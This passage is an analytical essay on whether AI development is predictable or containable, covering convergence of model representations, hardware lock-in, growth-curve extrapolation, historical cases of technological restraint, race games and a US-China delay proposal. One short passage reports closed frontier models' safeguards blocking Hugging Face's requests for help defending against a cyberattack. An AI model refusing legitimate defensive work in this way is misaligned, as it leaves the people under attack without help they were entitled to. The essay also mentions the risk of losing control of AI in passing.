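*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. On one measure of overall similarity, language models scored 0.864 before training and 0.612 after, so learning had made them less alike. Gröger and colleagues found this measure unreliable without correction, so the exact figures may not mean much. But they suggest that a shared architecture can make models look alike before they have learned anything about the world. The trained models resembled each other mainly in how they processed their input, and most of all on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

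*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that part of the agreement between models may come from spurious correlations. The safest reading is that capable models trained on human text and pictures learn to group many of the same things together. We can infer little from this about what they will do, since models that group things in the same way can still pursue different goals.

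### Ideas that suit the chips

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers another reason why researchers might agree on a design. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the computers and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can also fail because they don't suit the available computers and software, and researchers may then wrongly conclude that the ideas were bad.

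Neural networks trailed other AI methods for decades before becoming dominant. By 1986 researchers had a practical method for training networks with several layers, but ordinary processors did too few calculations at once to train large ones. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be good at the required arithmetic. In 2012 a Google team used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, researchers trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics chips. AlexNet, a network trained on two gaming chips, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

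The hardware lottery delayed neural networks by about a quarter of a century. A determinist could fairly reply that they still won in the end. But if gamers had wanted a different kind of chip, the delay might have been longer, or another approach might have led the field in the meantime.

Chips now favour the dominant design even more. Hooker warned that specialised hardware makes it increasingly expensive to try unusual ideas, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to chips built for transformers. Such chips may lead developers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise or blanks and refines many words at once instead of writing them in order.

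Researchers have some influence over the chips too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to develop algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build those machines. But a new chip supplier does not guarantee a new AI design. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. The result was another large language model. Huawei had designed its chips for the same kind of arithmetic as Nvidia's because its customers needed it.

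### Alternatives to the transformer

A standard transformer compares each word in a text with all the words before it, so a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Researchers have looked for more efficient methods. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A summary can lose details, however, and several companies have combined the two approaches. In late 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear each used about three layers of a more efficient method for every layer of full comparison.

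The Chinese company MiniMax used a similar mixture in one model, then returned to full comparison in the next. It explained that the mixture had done worse on complicated reasoning at large scale, and that the software for methods that need less computation was less mature. The first reason suggests that the transformer is better for some work, while the second is an example of Hooker's lottery. Because both reasons influenced the decision, historians who see only the result may find it hard to tell how much each mattered.

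A more radical alternative is to build a different kind of system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people could automate nearly every task, including AI research, with many specialised services rather than a single agent that pursues broad goals of its own. One service might design a circuit and another test it. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools in the market, and Mechanize's founders later made the same objection.

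So far the market has mostly favoured general models. Companies once built separate systems for translation, summarising and conversation, and now one model does all three and can also act as an agent. This supports Branwen and the founders of Mechanize. But a company can still use a general model as a narrow service by giving it one task, limited permissions and no memory of other work. Companies could therefore still choose to use AI as Drexler proposed, even if nobody returns to building a separate model for every job.

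### How chance can choose a winner

Popular designs attract more engineers, better software and more suitable chips, which make them more useful to the next developer. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this process in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). A simple version has two technologies, A and B. Half the adopters prefer A by 5 units and half prefer B by 5 units. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each adoption of a technology makes it worth 1 unit more to all later adopters.

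At first all adopters choose their own favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random. Once A leads by 6, even a person who prefers B does better with A, because 6 units of popularity outweigh 5 units of preference. Everyone then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. The same happens with B if it gets 6 ahead. On average, it takes 6² = 36 adoptions for one of them to get 6 ahead.

If A is ahead by k, and neither technology has won yet, A's chance of winning is (6 + k)/12. If the first three buyers happen to prefer A, or a government starts by ordering three units of A for its own reasons, that chance rises from 50 to 75 percent.

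In this model, one technology is certain to take over, but which one depends on chance. A historian who saw only the result might think the winner had been inevitable. Both technologies can survive, however, if the benefit of popularity is limited. For example, if popularity never adds more than 4 units in total, it can't outweigh a preference of 5, and people who prefer B will keep choosing it.

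The winner can also be the worse technology. Arthur gave an example in which technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 for the same number. Everyone chooses A, since it is better at the start and improves with each adoption. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if people had chosen it from the beginning.

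The best-known supposed case is the QWERTY keyboard. In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. People therefore kept using QWERTY even after August Dvorak patented a keyboard in 1936 that David considered faster.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). The evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came largely from a wartime US Navy study, which they considered badly designed and in which Dvorak may have been involved. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that harmful lock-in is rare, because anyone who knows of a much better product can profit by helping people switch. For example, a manufacturer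 could have paid to retrain typists if retraining would have made them much faster.

Their objection weakens the case for AI lock-in, because a large improvement would be worth billions and developers train new models often. They would probably not take decades to adopt a design that was clearly twice as good. But the objection applies only if someone can profit from the alternative and knows it is better, which may take years of expensive research to establish. A design whose reasoning was much easier for people to check might benefit everyone while bringing its developer little extra revenue. In that case, companies could stay with a less safe design even if they all knew about the safer one.

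### The same ability in different hands

Models with similar scores on ability tests can behave very differently, because developers decide what to train them to refuse. When Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used Zhipu's open-weight GLM model to defend itself, ＠IT reports. An attacker could also have used GLM for requests that the closed models block.

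Convergence in ability also does not determine who controls the systems. Ramamohan Paturi, a computer scientist who co-proposed the exponential time hypothesis, told AFP that publishing a proof does not give other people equal access to the tools that produced it (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Even a model that anyone can download may be impractical for many people to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Tom's Hardware, 2026).

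People also use similar models in different ways. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 were open-weight. Yet closed providers received 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The periods differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but heavy use need not bring much income. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that 73 percent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 percent open models. Companies that choose closed models pay partly for someone else to handle security, updates and maintenance.

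A gap of a few months could also matter much more during a takeoff. In the software-only singularity that Kokotajlo and Erdil debated, ten years of progress might happen in six months. At that speed, a company three months behind the leader would trail by what used to be five years of progress, even if it were following the same path.

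## Whether past trends can be projected as if they were laws

The idea that ten years of progress might fit into six months comes from extending a curve, and so do most predicted takeoff dates. Popper warned that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. But even a forecaster who is sure those conditions will last has to choose a curve, and several curves often fit the same data.

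Two hypothetical quantities both start at 1. The first grows by the same percentage every year, without limit. The second grows at nearly the same rate at first but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 100, which gives an S-curve. When the first has reached x, the second has reached 100/(1 + 99/x). The table also shows an S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000.

| Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
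|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 49.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 909 |

Three quantities can start at 1 and grow at almost the same rate at first, even if one keeps growing exponentially and the other two follow S-curves that level off at 100 and 10,000. When the exponential has risen tenfold, it is only about 9 percent ahead of the lower S-curve, and few measures of technology are accurate enough to show such a gap. Someone who has seen only that rise can't tell which curve they are looking at, so they can reasonably forecast the next doubling but have almost no evidence about the tenth.

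### Kurzweil's cascade and Modis's ceilings

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that people switch to a new method when the old one reaches its limits, so the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. His main example is computing, which went through five methods in the twentieth century, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. By his figures, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years until 1950, then every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth method to take over.

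Kurzweil extends this pattern to technology as a whole, whose rate of progress he thinks doubles about every decade. The twenty-first century would then contain (10/ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil puts the figure at about 20,000 because he expects the doubling time to shrink. If each doubling took twenty years instead of ten, the total would be about 900 years. There is no agreed unit for progress in general, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell which figure is right.

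Kurzweil's argument also needs each new method to arrive before the old one reaches its limits. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) says that the pressure to find a new method grows as the old one nears those limits. That is a good reason to expect people to search for a new method, but not to expect them to find one. He concedes that transport has stalled at the top of its S-curve, which he attributes to better communication meeting much of the need for travel. But airlines now carry more than twice as many passengers as in 2001, in aircraft that fly no faster. If a defender of the law can excuse every stalled technology this way, the law covers only technologies that have not stalled.

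Kurzweil's most persistent critic is the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replies that a series of S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil sees ever-shorter product cycles as evidence of acceleration, but Modis thinks they show that the larger curve is nearing its end, because in his scheme the steps get longer and bigger until the middle of that curve and then shorter and smaller. He imagines a labourer at a computer factory who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, and says the labourer could conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. But to know whether Modis or Kurzweil was right, the labourer would also have to know how much each new computer improved on the last.

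Modis estimates the minimum and maximum growth remaining in a trend. An S-curve falls 15 percent below its matching exponential when it reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling, so if no slowdown is visible yet, the ceiling is at least seven times the present level. For the maximum, he assumes that no growth process seriously affects society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, so anything that already matters can grow little more than tenfold. Applying this to computer chips, he expected less than an eightfold increase in transistors per processor. The Intel processor at the end of his chart had about 3 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, a different kind of chip released ten years later, has 80 billion.

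Some of his forecasts did much better. He fitted an S-curve to the share of American deaths caused by AIDS up to 1988, and the curve levelled off at 2.3 percent. The actual share stopped rising at about that level in the mid-1990s.

In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and forecast a ceiling of 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini point out that the share has since reached about 92 percent. An S-curve should suit this case unusually well, since a share of the population cannot exceed 100 percent. Because the fitted ceiling was still wrong, there is less reason to trust one fitted to technology as a whole.

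Modis called the forecast notional, and he allowed for a second S-curve after a decade or so of slow growth. Kurzweil likewise adds another S-curve when he adds a new method to his cascade. With enough S-curves, either of them can fit any history, but the fit doesn't help predict when the next curve will begin.

The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of curve. One of Modis's S-curves, fitted to world population since 1900, flattens out during this century. Another, fitted to population since the time of Christ, reaches its ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around 2700.

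Kurzweil and Modis argued over the same data. Modis had collected lists of turning points in history from scientists and reference works, and merged them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed all were equally important, which implied that a milestone brought more change the shorter the gap before the next one. By this measure, change rises steeply towards the present. Modis admits that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could produce the same pattern without any acceleration.

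An exponential and an S-curve both fitted the milestones well, but the exponential put the next one in 2009 and the S-curve put it in 2033. The exponential also implied that change would become infinite by 2023. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) instead counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years earlier than his S-curve had implied. He has refitted the S-curve and now expects another milestone of similar importance around 2050. The exponential clearly failed, but the new S-curve rests on 13 data points, which exclude AI because its size on this measure depends on when the next milestone comes.

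### Economic growth since the Stone Age

Economic output can at least be measured in a standard unit, and forecasts based on it go back to 1960. That year, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed that world population had grown faster than exponentially for two thousand years, meaning that its percentage growth rate rose as the population did. When they extended the curve, it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then halved as families had fewer children.

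Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies a similar equation to the output of the world economy. In simplified form it is

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

where y is output, t is time, and a and b are constants. The growth rate is a·y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes and the result is an ordinary exponential. If b is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite at

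t = y₀^(−b)/(ab)

where y₀ is output at the start. Take y₀ = 1, a = 0.03 and b = 0.5, so that growth begins at 3 percent a year. Output then becomes infinite after 1/(0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years and each later one takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years. If growth had stayed at 3 percent, the economy would have been about seven times its original size by then.

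Roodman estimated b at about 0.55 from figures for 10,000 BC to 2019. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lost invention could change the path, and hoped this would make infinite output possible but not certain. But starting from 2019, the chance that output would never become infinite was still only about 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. The 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure assumes that the equation is right. A reader who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the equation does not apply to this century should give far more weight to that 10 percent than to the 1 in 10⁶⁹.

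*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains why growth might speed up. Everyone can use the same idea at once, whereas only one farmer can plough a field at a time. Suppose an economy's output is its technology multiplied by everything else, such as workers and machines, and it starts with one unit of each. If people invest enough to double both, output rises from 1 to 2 × 2 = 4. They now have four times as much to invest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold in the first round and ninefold in the second. Standard models of growth avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model.

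Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and that something missing from the equation will eventually matter. He does not expect output to become infinite. New inventions take time to spread, for example, and growth may use up natural resources. When he added resources to a simulated economy, output exploded and then collapsed. The theory that explains past acceleration is therefore compatible with a boom, a disaster, or one after the other.

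Critics doubt that the acceleration followed such a smooth curve. The first two figures in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, and the earliest is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examined several datasets on early growth and found little support for a steady rise in the growth rate. Garfinkel thought the data clearly showed only one increase, around the Industrial Revolution.

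The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that economic growth came in three distinct phases, foraging, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate about a hundred times the previous one. Another jump of that size would cut the world economy's doubling time from about 19 years to ten weeks. But there have been only two such jumps, which is very little evidence that a third will come, and even less evidence of when it would happen.

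Roodman's own tests partly support the idea of phases. When he fitted his model only to earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the range it predicted, but growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicted. If his curve is right, growth should already be speeding up, whereas growth that comes in phases may stay steady for a long time until something new, perhaps AI, starts the next one.

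A commenter on Garfinkel's post replied that his evidence counts mainly against one version of the theory, in which b is 1 and the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for b, the growth rate rises by only about 46 percent each time the economy doubles, which is harder to rule out with poor data. *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. This is fair, but if the data are too poor to refute the curve, they can't be used to predict the date of a takeoff either.

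Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900 and shows no sign of speeding up, according to Davidson's report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, where Roodman also worked. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson argues that this is to be expected if ideas get harder to find, because steady growth then requires more and more researchers. Growth can accelerate only if extra output also produces extra people, which it no longer does in rich countries.

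AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers, because a company with more money can run more AI researchers straight away. Economic history is therefore some evidence that growth will accelerate if AI can do most research, but it is not evidence that AI will be able to do so by 2047 or any other date.

### Ideas against bottlenecks

In Fisher and Severini's scheme, whether technology stagnates, advances steadily or runs away depends on how fast new ideas grow compared with bottlenecks. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published the best-known evidence on this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by the amount of research behind it. According to Fisher and Severini, research productivity was falling in fields from farming to cancer treatment, and may be halving about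 every 13 years overall. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Growth depends on research productivity multiplied by research effort. If productivity halves every 13 years, effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth where it is. The three futures then look like this:

| Research effort doubles every | Growth rate after 40 years, relative to today | Outcome |
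|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.47 times | Stagnation |
| 13 years | About the same | Steady growth |
| 5 years | 30 times | Runaway growth |

The last figure is too high, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so productivity would fall more quickly. But the table shows that Bloom and colleagues' finding does not rule out acceleration if research effort grows fast enough to make up for the fall in productivity. The number of human scientists could hardly double every five years for long, but the amount of research that AI does could, at least while companies can get enough chips.

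This was largely theoretical until 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Research productivity seems to have risen if we count only human researchers, but AI is now part of the research effort too. If AI has quadrupled the total effort and the rate of progress has only doubled, productivity has halved. Ideas in AI may therefore still be getting harder to find, even though Anthropic is finding them faster. The new evidence weakens the argument that falling productivity leads to stagnation, but it doesn't show that productivity has stopped falling.

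The evidence also comes from one field over about a year. A one-off doubling of speed, after staff learned to use a powerful tool, would at first look the same as the start of a series of doublings. AI research also has fewer outside bottlenecks than most work. If a drug takes one year to design and nine years to test, an AI that designs it instantly brings it to patients in nine years instead of ten. Fisher and Severini report that some economists expect smaller gains from AI in fields such as management, where results are hard to measure, which is consistent with METR's warning that the acceleration may apply only to tasks a computer can grade.

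### Measuring ability with one number

Forecasters need a numerical measure of AI ability before they can extend a trend in it. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one, and it is a sensible way to compare old and new models that were given different tests.

An index of AI capability has no natural unit. If four models released a year apart score 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks linear. Another index might rank them in the same order but score them 2, 4, 8 and 16, which makes progress look exponential. Epoch's scale depends on a statistical assumption about how benchmark scores rise with ability, and a different assumption could turn a straight trend into a curve. Forecasters therefore need to check the index against an outside measure, such as how much work the models can do.

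The AI Futures Project's forecasting website now shows the Epoch index by default instead of effective compute. The group says it switched because effective compute depends on software efficiency, which nobody can calculate without first measuring ability, and because it now doubts that training compute alone determines what a model can do. But its forecasting model still assumes that the index rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in training compute, so forecasts that use the index still depend on that relationship.

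A single average also hides uneven performance. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an AI succeeds 99 percent of the time on nine of them and 50 percent of the time on the last. Its average success rate is 94 percent, but it completes the whole job only 46 percent of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.5). If AI research has a step like this, an average of benchmark scores could make full automation look closer than it is.

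An average can also hide unreliability. Suppose a model has a 97 percent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. Its benchmark score would look nearly perfect, but it would get five questions in a row right only 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵), and a hundred in a row about 5 percent of the time. An AI that works alone on a long research project may have to make hundreds of correct decisions in a row, unless it can notice and fix its mistakes.

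The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more basic objection in an open letter to Scott Alexander in October 2026. He argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity they can extrapolate from animals to humans to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

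Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever "intelligent" means exactly, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He pointed out that Pinker had been doubting further progress since GPT-2. He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. Psychologists have found a similar general factor in people and in rats.

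Alexander mocked Pinker's kind of argument by recalling a 2017 spoof paper by Garfinkel and others, which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because "size" might mean height, weight or volume. The joke works because a cruise ship is bigger than a person by all three measures. But today's AI is far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others. Alexander accepts this and expects the remaining gaps to close as models improve.

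The general factor supports Alexander's forecast less than it may seem to. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill all rise together, so one factor would explain much of the variation, but the cause is age rather than a single underlying ability. AI models may likewise improve at many things together because developers keep adding computing power and data. As long as that works, Alexander is right to expect the next model to be better at nearly everything. But the factor does not guarantee that every ability will improve at the same speed, and the slowest one might determine when AI can do research without people.

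Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually, but sees no convincing reason to expect that to happen just below human level. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know where progress will stop. AI already exceeds human ability in many fields, so a general limit at that level would be a strange coincidence.

Pinker's point about experiments doesn't depend on whether intelligence is one quantity. A machine better than people at every kind of reasoning would still have to wait for the results of a five-year medical trial. It might need fewer trials, or learn the same thing from old data. How much time it could save depends on medicine as well as AI, so an index of AI ability isn't enough to estimate it.

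## Whether a technology this valuable can be held back

A trend in AI continues only while companies keep paying for it and governments keep allowing it. Barnett and colleagues think both will, because nobody can refuse a technology that offers large and quick advantages. Amodei came close to agreeing in January 2026, when he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain it at all (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

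People can restrain a technology in three ways. They can delay it by developing it later than they could have, redirect it by developing a different version or putting it to different uses, or forgo it by never developing it or giving it up for good. A country that stops building reactors for ten years delays nuclear power. One that builds only reactors that are useless for making bombs redirects it, and one that permanently closes all its reactors forgoes it.

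In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) uses "slowing down" to include cutting funds for AI in general, moving people from dangerous projects to safer ones, and halting some kinds of work until someone shows that they are safe. Barnett and colleagues deny only that people can forgo a technology like AI, so examples of delay do not refute their claim.

### What people have held back

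Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the real test, because they have no substitute. Ten countries have built them, and one of these, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons. But in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, which also protected both countries.

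Most of the countries that considered building nuclear weapons chose not to, but some built them. How reassuring this is for AI depends on how many developers it would take to cause a disaster. If one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough, stopping three-quarters of AI projects would help only by delaying the first such superintelligence.

Several countries have given up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. France kept its plants and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, from AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, estimates the losses from such decisions at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Barnett and colleagues are right that cheap substitutes made nuclear power easier to give up, but by these estimates giving it up was still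 expensive.

Human cloning is a better example of worldwide restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetic changes to humans, even without an agreement between them, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But cloning is a poor guide to how people will treat AI because, as Barnett and colleagues argue, it would pay off very slowly. A reader commenting on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* notes that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

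Countries also agreed to give up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union cheated. The United States renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 it joined Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a treaty that banned them but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly enlarged its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, but the United States did not restart its own programme. It already had nuclear weapons, and biological weapons are unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them.

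Supersonic airliners are a more doubtful example of a valuable technology being held back. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time, but only 14 ever entered service, and the last flew in 2003. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. But Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary jets, so it might have failed anyway. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, so supersonic airliners may only have been delayed.

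Barnett and colleagues cite two bans that failed. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but Samuel Slater memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, emigrated in 1789 and had an American mill running a year later, 21 years after Arkwright's patent. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, but people copied encryption software across the internet, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of its controls. In both cases a government tried to keep foreigners from getting something that its own citizens went on using. These failures show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but they don't show that countries could never agree to do without one.

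Grace also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans a year. People neglected the drug rather than deliberately holding it back, and AI is unlikely to be neglected because investors already recognise its value. Her example of strep A vaccines is a closer comparison, because American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. People may hold back a technology that would greatly benefit society if they would receive none of the benefit themselves and would be blamed for an accident.

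### Why some restraint lasted

| Technology | Result | Substitutes | Advantage to users | Who had to hold back | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, most do not | An ally's protection | Very large and quick | A few dozen governments | Partly |
| Nuclear power | Some countries gave it up | Coal, gas, dams | Modest | Each country separately | Easily |
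| Human cloning | No known case | Ordinary reproduction | Small and very slow | Many laboratories | Poorly |
| Biological weapons | Most countries gave them up, the Soviet Union cheated | Other weapons | Uncertain | Many governments | Poorly |
| Supersonic airliners | None in service since 2003 | Slower jets | Hours saved per flight | A few manufacturers | Easily |
| Textile machinery | Spread after a delay | None as good | Large and quick | Everyone who knew the designs | Poorly |
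| Encryption | Spread within years | None as good | Large and quick | Anyone with a computer | Hardly at all |

Efforts to hold back a technology have worked best when people had a substitute for it or would have gained little from it for a long time. AI is like textile machinery and encryption, which had no full substitute and offered gains soon. Specialised AI tools can only partly substitute for systems that can do a whole job.

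The small number of actors and the ease of checking on them are more encouraging. Anyone can copy a finished model, as people copied encryption software, but training a leading one takes a huge number of chips. Only a few companies can design or make those chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. This makes AI development easier to monitor than work in a biological laboratory, at least until better algorithms let developers use far fewer chips.

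Maas lists other conditions that helped hold back technologies in the past, such as a long development period with nothing to sell, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA could end a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" because it was paying for the work. Today companies sell each new model and use the money to build the next. Public dislike was weak when Maas wrote in 2022 but has since grown. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Americans in both parties are objecting to data centres and many communities are trying to block them.

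### Technologies that nobody remembers

Any such comparison depends on which cases historians know about. People remember new weapons and broken treaties better than proposals that nobody built. Few people have heard, for example, of the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas adds that when people learn of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

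Suppose that people were tempted by 100 technologies, built 60 and gave up 40. If historians remember 90 percent of the first group but only 20 percent of the second, they will know of 54 that were built and 8 that were given up. They will think restraint happens about 13 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent.

Someone looking for restraint can make the opposite mistake and count technologies that would have failed anyway. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need analysis. One is the electric car, which lost to petrol in the early twentieth century partly, he says, because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. But early batteries were also heavy and slow to charge. If half of the 40 abandoned technologies in the example would have failed anyway, true restraint falls to 20 percent. Maas's list also has the same gap as the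 lists of duplicated inventions. Nobody has counted the technologies that were never at risk of being given up, so the list shows that people sometimes refuse technologies that look valuable, but not how often.

### A race between two countries

The argument that AI is irresistible usually assumes that each country would lose by holding back. A simple game shows when this is true. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets T and the other gets 0. The table lists country A's payoff first.

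| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If T is 4, A does better by racing no matter what B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people usually have it in mind when they call a race unavoidable.

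If T is 2, A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B holding back. Holding back gives A an average of 3p, and racing gives it 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p, so holding back is better if p > ½. Two countries that trust each other to hold back can then both do so without anyone forcing them to, while two that don't will race, and either way their expectations will turn out to be right.

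Beliefs about danger help determine T, the value a leader places on racing alone. A leader who values winning at 4 but sees a 50 percent chance of losing control of the AI and getting nothing should value racing alone at only 2. Grace makes a more extreme version of this point, noting that the whole world avoids eating sand without any treaty because nobody wants to eat it. If every government were convinced that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, nobody would need to enforce a ban.

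Verification can change the payoffs even if beliefs about danger stay the same. Suppose T is 4, but inspectors have a two-thirds chance of detecting cheating early enough for the other side to catch up, after which both get 1. Cheating is then worth 4 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ = 2 on average, and being cheated is worth ⅔ instead of 0. Holding back now gives A 3p + ⅔(1 − p), which is more than the 1 + p from cheating whenever p is above ¼. Inspections therefore make cheating less attractive and reduce how much trust each side needs.

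More players make agreement harder. If ten countries each have a 90 percent chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. The game also leaves out small steps. Real governments can slow down a little, watch what happens and then decide whether to go further, so they risk less than a country that can choose only once.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for changing this game is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). Its main scenario, Plan A, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

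Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then track down existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that auditors from both sides can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI ability together and stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human minds. They keep these systems under heavy guard and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

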